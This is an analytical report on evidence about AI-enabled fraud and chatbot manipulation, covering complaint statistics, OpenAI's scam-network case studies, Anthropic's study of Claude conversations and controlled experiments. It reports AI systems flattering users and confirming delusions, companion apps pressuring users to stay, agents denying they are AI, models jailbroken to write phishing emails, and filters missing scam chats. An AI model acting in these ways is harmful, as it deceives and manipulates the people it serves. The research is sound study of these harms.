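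Recognition may also vary with age, with older victims less likely to suspect AI. AI appears in 2.7% of complaints from people aged 17 or younger and 1.6% of those from people aged 60 or over. But the two groups also suffer different crimes, which may explain some of the gap. Extortion is the most common complaint among the young, and some of those cases may involve sexual deepfakes.

The FBI concludes too much from its figures on investment scams, which cost over $8 billion in total but only $632 million where victims mentioned AI. It says this demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but we would see the same gap if most of those scams had used no AI.

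Some victims also blame AI when a criminal used none. The recorded share therefore combines two groups:

recorded AI share = (true AI share × chance that a victim of AI mentions it) + (share without AI × chance that a victim mentions AI anyway).

With invented numbers, two very different situations produce the FBI's 2.2%.

| | AI is common but hard to spot | AI is rare but often suspected |
|---|---|---|
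| True AI share | 10% | 1% |
| AI victims who mention AI | 20% | 50% |
| Other victims who mention AI | 0.25% | 1.7% |
| Recorded AI share | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Complaints alone can't show which column is closer to the truth. Investigators could narrow the range by taking a random sample of complaints, whether or not they mention AI, and examining the recordings, messages and seized equipment. This would be slow, and in many cases no useful evidence would survive, but we would learn more from even a few hundred well-documented cases than from another year of the same totals.

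### When AI gets the credit for all fraud

Victims who wrongly suspect AI inflate counts of AI fraud by a few cases at a time, but journalists and databases can inflate them far more by attributing a whole country's fraud to AI. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), for example, puts losses to payment fraud in 2025 at £1.28 billion across 4.06 million cases. These figures cover all payment fraud, including card fraud and fake sellers, whether or not AI was involved.

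IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* (2026) labels a figure of £1.28 billion "AI-driven payment fraud in the UK". *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, puts the same figure next to the FBI's $893 million as though both measured AI fraud. The £1.28 billion is about 133 times the losses that British police linked to AI, so it would be a very misleading estimate of the cost of AI fraud.

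A more common mistake is to report a rise in fraud and name AI as the reason without counting the cases that involved it. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) reports that losses from people tricked into transferring money rose by nearly a fifth, and cites UK Finance's view that AI has created a "lower barrier for entry". In *ID theft and stolen accounts were big in 2025*, Lipson (2026) reports a record number of fraud cases and says generative AI has made fraud quicker and easier. Cifas, a fraud prevention database, recorded almost 445,000 cases in 2025, but this was an increase of only 6%.

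British loss figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that voice cloning has set off a wave of successful impersonation fraud in Britain. UK Finance reports that losses to "CEO fraud" and impersonation scams, where a cloned voice or a fake executive should help most, fell to record lows in 2025. Losses to purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. UK Finance credits the falls to banks' investment in prevention and to public education, so AI could have made impersonation more convincing while banks got better at stopping the payments. Fake celebrity endorsements could also have added to the investment losses.

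### Estimates from companies that sell protection

Some of the strongest claims about AI in UK Finance's report are in a foreword by two companies that sell fraud-detection technology, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin. They write that criminals use AI to personalise and automate attacks, and that AI agents are likely to be the next "force multiplier". The foreword also includes Nasdaq Verafin's estimate that consumers worldwide lost £430 billion to fraud in 2025, and a 62% increase in scam attempts that BioCatch recorded at nine British financial institutions.

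Neither number measures AI fraud. The £430 billion is an estimate for all fraud and is more than 600 times the FBI's AI-related losses, so quoting it in a discussion of AI gives a very inflated impression. BioCatch counts attempts, most of which may have failed, whereas UK Finance counts only cases in which somebody lost money. Those cases rose by 11%, and losses rose by 4%.

The companies have a commercial interest in the threat, and their foreword recommends the kind of technology they sell. BioCatch's data shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, since they cover over a hundred million accounts and could reveal attacks that customers never report. But predictions about AI agents should not be added to recorded losses or used to replace data missing because victims can't tell whether AI was used. The UK's National Assessment Centre, which has no product to sell, also judges that fraudsters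 increasingly use generative AI. Its assessment draws on intelligence and public sources, and gives more support to the companies' claim that the threat is growing than to their claims about its scale.

### Asking everyone, not just those who complain

Surveys can reach people who never contacted the police. The research organisation NORC surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,682 American adults in March and April 2026 for Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026). The margin of error was about two percentage points. Asked which types of cyberattack or scam attempt they had "ever personally encountered", 91% chose at least one.

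The survey counted even an unexpected spam message from a stranger, which 78% of respondents had received. About a third said that a scammer had pretended to be someone they knew. Only 17% had lost money, and more than half of them never got it back.

None of the options printed in the report mentions AI, so the 91% measures scams in general. But the headline of CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* continues "as AI fuels fraud, Consumer Reports finds". The article attributes its explanation of how AI makes scams cheaper to experts who spoke to CBS.

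The median loss among people who had lost money was $235, while the average complaint to the FBI involved $20,699. A few very large losses can raise an average far above the median, but people are also more likely to report a large loss to the FBI than a small one. The FBI's AI share may be a poor guide to the smaller scams that most victims experience. AI could be more common in those scams, since cheap automated text suits a scam that takes $235 from each person, or less common, since a fake online shop hardly needs it.

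A survey's wording can greatly change its results. *Surge in scams and cyber exposure reshapes consumer risk landscape* (Bolivar, 2026) covers a survey by the identity-protection company Iris Powered by Generali, in which 26% of American adults said they had fallen victim to a scam in the past 12 months. Consumer Reports' survey found a much lower figure, 17%, even though it asked about a lifetime. It counted only people who had lost money, at least temporarily, while Iris's respondents may have included people who clicked on a link or gave away a password.

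### Users who felt manipulated

The FBI's list of crime types has no category for a chatbot manipulating its own user, which is often not a crime, so evidence has to come from asking users. Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems between July and September 2024. Participants described a conversation with an AI system that had affected them badly, including what the system did and what was going on in their lives at the time.

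The researchers analysed 290 of these accounts, 70% of which involved ChatGPT. They identified 19 harmful behaviours in four groups, one of which they called "Manipulation and Psychological Control Tactics". Participants often described persuasive systems that pushed their own version of events. Across all four groups, about half of the accounts described interference with daily life, and in 7.6% the effects lasted up to a year or more.

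These percentages don't measure how common such harm is, because the researchers accepted only people who had already had a bad experience. The sample was also young, with about three-quarters aged 18 to 35. But participants described the harm themselves, and more than half had asked the system for advice, so the study shows that people can experience manipulation in ordinary use.

Chandra and colleagues recorded what people perceived, which can differ from what happened. Someone may feel manipulated by a chatbot that simply disagreed with them. Missing real manipulation seems to be the worse error, because people who didn't notice the influence would never have qualified for the survey. Fraud victims usually discover that their money is gone, but manipulated users may never realize they were manipulated.

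### Does the public see what experts miss?

In a survey described in Aspen Digital's *Take9* (2026), 44% chose "cybercrimes such as fraud and identity theft" as their main worry about the internet, while 25% chose threats to national security. But the question was about the internet and listed fraud as a possible answer, so the result does not show that people associate fraud with AI, or that they would name it as a harm of AI more readily than developers and researchers do.

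The closest study of AI itself is *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers who had coded 499 incidents by hand. They wrote 24 short scenarios, based on reported incidents, about an imaginary chatbot. In one, a user cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks the chatbot for recipes. Each scenario illustrated one of 12 kinds of failure, including malicious use, and eight experts checked which failures it showed. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 960 Americans recruited online and asked what could go wrong, how likely it was, and who should deal with it.

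Participants generally knew about failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of problems that arise earlier, such as in how developers collect data. Fraud only partly fits this pattern, because victims see the output as a phone call or an advertisement, with nothing to connect it to a chatbot. Manipulation by the system appears in the answers themselves, but recognising it takes more than checking a fact.

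Li and colleagues also cite a study by Tolsdorf and colleagues, who used a taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues to measure how people perceive the risks of chatbots. Participants considered most of the risks unlikely, except unhelpful answers and misinformation. The taxonomy includes malicious use, so this result is some evidence against the idea that the public sees a danger in chatbots that experts overlook.

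None of these surveys included a question about fraud that both the public and experts answered. The eight experts in the Waso study classified scenarios and did not rank harms. A fair test would be to ask both groups, without listing options, what harm they expect from AI in the coming year, and count how many mention scams or manipulation. On present evidence, people readily name fraud when asked about the internet, but there is no good sign that they do so more readily than experts when asked about AI.

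## Records from deployed systems

Victims can report only what they noticed, but AI companies hold records of what fraudsters typed into their systems and what chatbots wrote to users. Outsiders can rarely read those records, so most of the public evidence from them comes from the companies. OpenAI publishes case studies of fraud that describe how criminals use ChatGPT but give little idea of how many do. On manipulation by chatbots, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude found each of the most serious problems it looked for in fewer than one in a thousand.

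### A scam network in Poipet

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts whose users were probably working in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that public reports have often linked to scam compounds. The users ran investment, romance, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time and often combined them. For example, a scammer might win someone's trust through a dating profile and then mention an opportunity in cryptocurrency or gold.

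OpenAI divides scams into three stages, which it calls the ping (making contact), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (taking the money). For the ping, the Poipet scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate WhatsApp and Telegram messages, create social media posts, and research material for fake dating profiles. In the zing, they promised guaranteed returns, declared love, or warned that a bonus was about to expire. They sometimes asked the target to keep the conversation secret, much as Sharon Brightwell's caller told her not to explain the withdrawal to her bank. In the sting, they told people to pay a deposit, an activation fee or a fine for a crime they hadn't committed, and to send a screenshot of the transfer.

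The network also used ChatGPT to make images that supported these stories, including forged passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and a fake cryptocurrency trading screen.

Some of the work was office administration. Users translated messages between staff, kept records of workers' debts and fines, and made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that offered flights, meals and visas. A few conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI couldn't determine anyone's circumstances, but notes that gangs in the region trap people in scam work, so some users may have been victims themselves.

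The investigation began with a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI banned the accounts, passed information to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return. It did not publish how many accounts it banned or how long they had been active. Judging by the scammers' messages, they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, and some victims may have lost thousands of dollars each, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

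Testing the model alone could have caught part of this. A developer can check before release whether the model refuses to make a picture of a passport, which is a suspicious request in most contexts. But there are almost no grounds for refusing to translate a friendly message.

### Mostly translation

In the earlier cases too, scammers used ChatGPT mostly for translation and other simple tasks. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), every scam operation the company had banned that year used AI mainly to do familiar work faster or on a larger scale. In one operation, scammers showed people who joined a WhatsApp group a fake conversation between an investment expert and several investors, some keen and some less sure. The scammers had written every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block.

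The most automated operation is "Date Bait", described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The scammers, probably in Cambodia, bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman the man wanted to meet, and sent him to Telegram. There, automated messages and staff using ChatGPT pressed him to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "missions". The scammers also used ChatGPT to help write daily reports that listed each man's "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take from him in a final payment.

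Here AI took over some of the labour that makes romance scams expensive. But OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason men responded, and that how a scam reaches people matters a good deal, however much AI it uses. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' argument that writing messages was already cheap and that distribution may cost more.

A third operation, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers who could recover the losses, and one of their websites imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where a victim might go for help. They used OpenAI's models to make fake bar association cards and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from asking anyone else for advice. This case has better outside support than the other two, because the FBI and at least one of the law firms the scammers impersonated publicly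 warned about the scam.

### How much of a scam OpenAI can see

Scammers' requests often look innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be part of a fraud or of somebody's normal job. The company therefore looks for patterns in how accounts behave instead of judging single messages. Even so, the Poipet investigation began with outside help, and so did one into a fake-job scam, which followed a tip from Meta, the owner of WhatsApp (OpenAI, 2025). A messaging company can see complaints from the people who receive the messages, but OpenAI generally can't.

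A ban also covers only one company's service. OpenAI found that criminals and propagandists increasingly use several models, and one group involved in phishing asked ChatGPT how to automate more of its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor.

Once a scam moves to Telegram or a bank, OpenAI knows mainly what the scammers paste into ChatGPT. It writes that Date Bait was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but in its impact assessment it says only that the network may have had hundreds of targets at once and brought in thousands of dollars a day. Scammers also have a reason to exaggerate when they report to a supervisor. OpenAI's own figures need some care too, since it converts one demand for 20.5 million rupiah to $12,000, when the sum was worth closer to $1,200.

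By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks that broke its rules, but these included hackers and political influence campaigns as well as fraudsters. A company also chooses which cases to publish, and is unlikely to include a scam that it took a year to detect. The reports are good evidence that OpenAI investigates fraud, which weakens the charge that it ignores the problem. To judge how well it investigates, outsiders would need to know how many scam accounts it missed and how long the ones it caught had been running before it banned them.

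### Three scam checks for every scam

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers used it to commit them. OpenAI did not repeat the estimate in its February 2026 accounts of scams or its July 2026 report on Poipet, so the estimate is best treated as a claim about 2025.

OpenAI did not explain how it calculated the figure, and its descriptions of what it counted vary. Its newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, published shortly before the October report, compares the number of people protecting themselves with the number of attempts by scammers. At an event, Jack Stubbs, one of the company's threat investigators, compared interactions with attempts, according to OpenAI. The newsletter also puts scam checks at about 15 million messages a month but gives no matching number for messages from scammers.

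The missing number is hard to obtain because OpenAI can count only the scam use it recognises. A person who asks "Is this a scam?" is easy to identify, but a scammer asking for a translation may look like any other user. If OpenAI recognised only a third of scam use, a three-to-one ratio among recognised cases would mean that the two kinds of use were equally common.

Even an accurate ratio would not compare the good done with the harm. One fraudulent message can go to thousands of people, while many checks may concern messages that the user would have ignored anyway. OpenAI did see ChatGPT correctly identify every scam operation in the October 2025 report for someone who asked about it. Such a check also shows the company the scam from the target's side, which it rarely sees. But the people most worried about scams may not be the ones who check. In a survey that OpenAI cites, 36% of American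 adults had used AI to help spot a scam, compared with 16% of older Americans.

### One week of conversations with Claude

The study of Claude is *Who's in Charge?*, cited earlier for its findings about user ratings. Anthropic's researchers and two academic colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

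A small model first removed conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical work. It also removed those in which the user had malicious intent, so the study is not evidence about fraud. This left 110,233 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each for three kinds of risk:

- *Reality distortion*: Claude could lead the user to believe something false.
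- *Value judgment distortion*: the user hands moral judgements over to Claude.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to reflect their own values, such as what to write to a partner.

The ratings ran from none to severe. For example, failing to correct a wrong statistic would be mild reality distortion, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot would be severe. The table gives the approximate rates Anthropic published with the study.

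| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The risks were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

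Opus also classified conversations by the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to Claude and dependence on it. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, about 1 in 1,200 showed severe attachment, and about 1 in 2,500 showed severe dependence. The three kinds of risk were generally more common where these signs were stronger.

These are all rates of *potential* harm. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude.

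### Obliging the user

Anthropic stresses that users "are not being passively manipulated". They ask Claude what to do or whether they are right, and Claude complies. This description seems fair for users who repeatedly ask for help with text messages to a romantic interest. In some of those conversations, Claude's advice included psychological manipulation tactics, so the person at risk of manipulation was the recipient.

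The description is less convincing for the severe cases of reality distortion. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. They asked questions like "am I crazy?", and Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another group, Claude confirmed that users were prophets or gods, much as ChatGPT allegedly did with Michael Lines. Someone in that state who asks for confirmation is hardly choosing freely to give up their judgement. At least some of these conversations probably count as manipulation by the system, but the study has no separate category for manipulation, so we cannot tell from its rates how many do.

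Reality distortion also tended to grow during a conversation. In most of the groups that the researchers examined, users built larger claims on each confirmation, which supports the argument that tests of single replies miss harm. The most common cause of the distortion was flattering agreement, and Claude rarely invented anything outright.

Users also rated risky conversations more highly in a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Where there were signs of actual harm, approval was below average if users had acted on Claude's words against their own values, which they often regretted, but remained above average if they had come to believe something false. A company that relied on ratings would therefore learn of cases such as a regretted message to an ex-partner, but could miss a user's growing delusion because the user rated the conversation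 well.

Training on human preferences does not necessarily make this worse. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite risky replies and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They then picked the highest-scoring answers using a standard preference model, a program trained to score how good a reply is. This barely changed the share of risky answers, so the preference model did little to filter them out.

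The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risk rose over the year, especially from about June 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Models may also have improved, leaving users fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, so that risky conversations made up more of the ratings.

### When the harm is rarer than the errors

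To check the classifier, the researchers compared Opus's ratings with human ratings of 50 conversations, with seven ratings per conversation. Opus chose the same level as the human rating in 74% of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96%. This agreement is reasonable for such a subjective task, but being off by one level can mean confusing moderate with severe.

Small errors matter a great deal when the thing being measured is rare. The rate for severe reality distortion, 0.076%, corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or roughly 1% of those that Opus rated. Suppose that Opus wrongly applied the label to just 1 in 200 of the other conversations it rated:

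about 110,000 conversations × 1/200 ≈ 550 false cases.

Nearly half of the recorded cases would then be mistakes, and a check of 50 conversations could easily miss an error that uncommon.

The first, smaller model made errors in the opposite direction. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, it threw out about 12% of those that the full classifier would have marked as a moderate or severe risk. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower than the published ones. The researchers warn against treating the numbers as precise. The evidence that severe cases are uncommon is stronger than the evidence that the rate is 1 in 1,300 rather than, say, 1 in 2,000.

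### From rates to people

A rare harm can still affect many people if a system is popular enough. The researchers illustrate this with a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At the rate they found for severe reality distortion, this gives

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day.

A tester who held 1,000 typical conversations with the same chatbot would have nearly an even chance of seeing no severe case at all.

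The figure of 76,000 a day is for conversations, and the number of people depends on how often the same person returns. The 532,000 such conversations in a week could involve anywhere from 76,000 people, if the same people returned every day, to 532,000, if each conversation involved a different person. Someone with a growing delusion seems quite likely to return, but the study examined each conversation separately, so it cannot show how often this happens.

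With a rate per user, the calculation is simpler. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to a news report cited in the study. If some harm affected 1 in 10,000 of them each week (an invented rate), then

800,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 80,000 people a week.

It would happen to 80,000 people, though most users would never see it. Claude's rates shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT in this way, because they are per conversation and because the two systems behave differently and attract different users.

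### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Outsiders can test a company's product themselves instead of relying on its records. De Freitas and colleagues did this in the companion app audit described earlier, which found that 37.4% of replies to a goodbye on five apps were manipulative. The apps were the ones the public uses, but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each chat and the goodbyes came from a prepared list, although the paper describes the 1,200 goodbyes as "real". The audit therefore shows that the apps send manipulative replies, but not how often real users receive them.

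The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, whose shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
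| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Restraint | Writes as if the user can't leave without permission | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% |

These replies are closer to manipulation by the system than most of what the study of Claude measured, because the user had not asked for them and had just said they wanted to stop. But the apps' owners did not necessarily write them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and on Character.ai users create the characters. A character that a user wrote as a possessive boyfriend will probably object when someone tries to leave.

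A chatbot can respond this way only if people say goodbye instead of just closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues checked this in records of real conversations. They found a goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 on the wellness app Flourish. If users of the five apps behaved similarly, the share of all conversations with a manipulative farewell would be between

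11.5% × 37.4% ≈ 4% and 23.2% × 37.4% ≈ 9%.

This estimate is rough because Cleverbot was not in the audit and Flourish produced no manipulative replies. It is still far higher than any of the severe rates for Claude, though pressuring a user to stay is usually much less serious than confirming a delusion. People were more likely to say goodbye after longer conversations, and did so in more than half of the longest ones. At that rate, nearly one in five long conversations would end with an attempt to make the user stay, so the heaviest users would encounter these tactics most often.

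## Controlled experiments on fraud and manipulation

The audit of companion apps counted manipulative replies, but a count cannot show how many people such replies would sway. Experiments measure this by comparing people who encounter a tactic with similar people who do not, preferably with random assignment. They show that AI systems can win strangers' trust by text message and steer people's choices. The effects range from zero to more than 30 percentage points, and adding manipulative tactics often makes little difference. The measured outcomes, such as installing an app or staking a dollar, are harmless substitutes for real damage.

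### A week of texting

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could replace a human in the weeks of conversation that romance scams take. Each of 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, texted two strangers on WhatsApp for seven days and agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each. One stranger was a university employee with six hours of training for the role, and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the volunteers thought both were people. Both followed plans based on real scammers' playbooks, although the conversations stayed platonic.

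On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers, compared with 18% for the human partners. The volunteers also gave the agent higher scores on questionnaires about trust (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time if people trusted both partners equally). They sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one volunteer described its company as "almost addictive".

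The evidence on trust is stronger than the evidence on the app. With 22 volunteers, the percentages correspond to about 10 people who installed the app for the agent and 4 who did so for the human. Since everyone had both partners, only the people who installed one app but not the other help to compare them. If the four who said yes to the human also said yes to the agent, six people favoured the agent and nobody favoured the human. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both apps, the split was 10 to 4, which is much weaker evidence because chance would produce one at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

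Some of the gap may also come from the apps themselves, because the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the agent recommended a productivity app. The human partners were not experienced criminals, and Gressel and colleagues think real scammers would do better. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, some for lack of time or interest, so those who stayed may have enjoyed chatting with strangers more than most people do.

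Some volunteers did suspect the agent. One asked if it was using AI to write its replies, and believed its claim to be typing between work projects. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since oddities that people had explained away now made sense. The researchers had also instructed the agent to deny being an AI. In a separate test, they gave similar instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked the models 300 times whether they were AI. None of the models admitted it.

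Commercial filters would probably not have caught the agent. The researchers tested three filters on 250 week-long romance-scam conversations written by GPT-4.1. The conversations stopped before anyone asked for money, and each message on its own was merely friendly. One filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax-scam conversations but only 2% of the romance scams, and those were false alarms set off by innocent messages.

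Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them trafficking victims. About 87% of the staff in one operation worked on making contact and building trust, and senior staff took over to extract money. All 34 people interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily. None described an AI system that handled the whole trust-building stage alone. One reason operations still used people for this stage was that forced labour was cheaper. The experiment therefore tests something scammers could do but most were not yet doing at the time of the interviews.

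### Phishing emails to older people

Phishing is easier to test, because a click on a link is a clear outcome. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California, who each received one to three emails. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the study. Twelve people (11%) clicked. Because the group was small, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

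The rate per email was lower, because many people received more than one:

12 clicks ÷ 268 emails ≈ 4.5%.

A fraudster who sends each person a single email should expect something nearer the lower figure.

The trial's main weakness is that every email came from an AI system. It shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people, but without a group that received emails written by people, it cannot show whether AI made the phishing any more effective.

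The differences in click rates between models are not good evidence that some models write better phishing emails than others, because the emails used different templates and the numbers are small. Recipients clicked on eight of the 91 emails from Meta's model, three of the 83 from Grok, one of the 22 from Claude, and none of the 33 from GPT or the 40 from DeepSeek. By a common rule of thumb, zero clicks in 33 emails is consistent with a true rate as high as about 3 ÷ 33, or 9%, which is roughly the rate for Meta's model.

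The earlier study *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) did have comparison groups. It personalised its emails using information about each of the 101 participants. The click rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, 56% for AI emails that a person could edit, and 12% for control emails. The researchers concluded that AI performed on par with experts.

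The comparison between AI and the experts is imprecise. If the four groups were about the same size, each had around 25 people, and the true gap could have been more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The study gives much stronger evidence that the AI emails worked better than the control emails. Its results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern models from 2024. Comparing them with the later trial doesn't show that older people are harder to fool than the earlier participants, because the later trial used templates instead of emails tailored to each person.

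Neither study measured losses. One of the people who clicked in California, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. An experiment that ends at the click doesn't measure how often a fraud fails at a later step, such as when a bank declines the payment.

### Assistants with hidden aims

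An assistant can mislead people without pretending to be human. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 adults to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o. The helpful assistant tried to serve the user's interests. The manipulative one secretly tried to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

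Each participant considered three imaginary situations. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, while others dealt with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product might cost more than the user's budget or not exist, and a harmful response to a conflict might be to blame oneself for everything. Participants rated the options, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

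| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives different figures for purchases (35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim), but the detailed results add up to 100% only with the figures in the table.

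The hidden aim raised the rate of harmful shifts by about 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for emotional problems. These effects are large and unlikely to be due to chance. The simplest tests treated each participant's three decisions as if they came from three people, which overstates the certainty, but the difference was still clear in a model that allowed for this.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret because there was no comparison group without an assistant. With the helpful assistant, 31.7% of purchase decisions shifted towards the good option, compared with 5.3% when the assistant had a hidden aim. Part of the gap in harmful choices may therefore be due to the helpful assistant's good advice rather than to manipulation. Switching from one harmful option to another also counted as a harmful shift, so not every harmful shift meant giving up a good choice.

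Sabour and colleagues conclude that people were more susceptible in financial decisions because harmful shifts were more common there. But harmful shifts were more common in financial decisions even with the helpful assistant. The hidden aim made a similar difference in both areas, so the evidence that people were more susceptible in financial decisions is fairly weak.

Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchase situations, 86.8% of those with the hidden-aim assistant did, compared with 97.5% of those with the helpful one. In their general impressions, 13.2% of the hidden-aim group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of the group whose assistant had the list of tactics. That assistant was no better at producing harmful choices, so at least for purchases, the tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice.

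The researchers gave the assistants hidden aims and each participant's personality test results. The trial therefore shows what a hostile assistant could do with such information, but measuring how often ordinary chatbots mislead people requires records of real use. The products were also imaginary and unbranded, so participants could not look up reviews or ask a friend who owned one.

### From raw counts to an effect

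Google DeepMind tested manipulation on a much larger scale in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), recruiting 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal of promoting one side. For some participants, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and for others, they told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking with the model.

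In the investment experiment, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They then received a real bonus of about a dollar, or the local equivalent, and could keep it or stake some of it on the strategy they had chosen. Among those who had talked with the version told to manipulate, 713 of 1,144 staked money. In the card group, 531 of 1,020 did. The shares and the difference between them are:

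713 ÷ 1,144 = 62.33%

531 ÷ 1,020 = 52.06%

62.33% − 52.06% = 10.27 percentage points.

This is the *risk difference*, and it means that about one extra person in ten staked money. To see how much chance could have affected it, we can calculate its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants:

√(0.6233 × 0.3767 ÷ 1,144 + 0.5206 × 0.4794 ÷ 1,020) ≈ 0.0212, or 2.12 points.

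A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side:

10.27 ± 1.96 × 2.12 ≈ 6.1 to 14.4 points.

The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference, but the true effect could be anywhere from 6 to 14 points.

Akbulut and colleagues report the same result as an *odds ratio* of 1.52. The odds of staking money were 713 to 431 after talking with the AI and 531 to 489 after reading the cards, and the odds ratio is the first divided by the second. The share of people who staked money was about 20% higher with the AI (62 in every hundred, compared with 52), though the odds ratio is easy to misread as a 52% increase.

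It is less clear that the extra stakes were harmful. The bonus could double, stay the same or halve, so staking it was not obviously a mistake. People staked it on their own final strategy, which was not necessarily the one the AI had promoted. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that talking with the AI may have helped participants engage with the details of the funds, so some of the 10 points could come from greater interest or confidence rather than manipulation.

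By contrast, the experiment found no clear effect on spending on health supplements, though it cannot rule out a small one. After talking with the version told to manipulate, 117 of 1,059 people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement, compared with 102 of 1,051 in the card group. The difference is 1.3 percentage points, with an interval from about −1.3 to 3.9.

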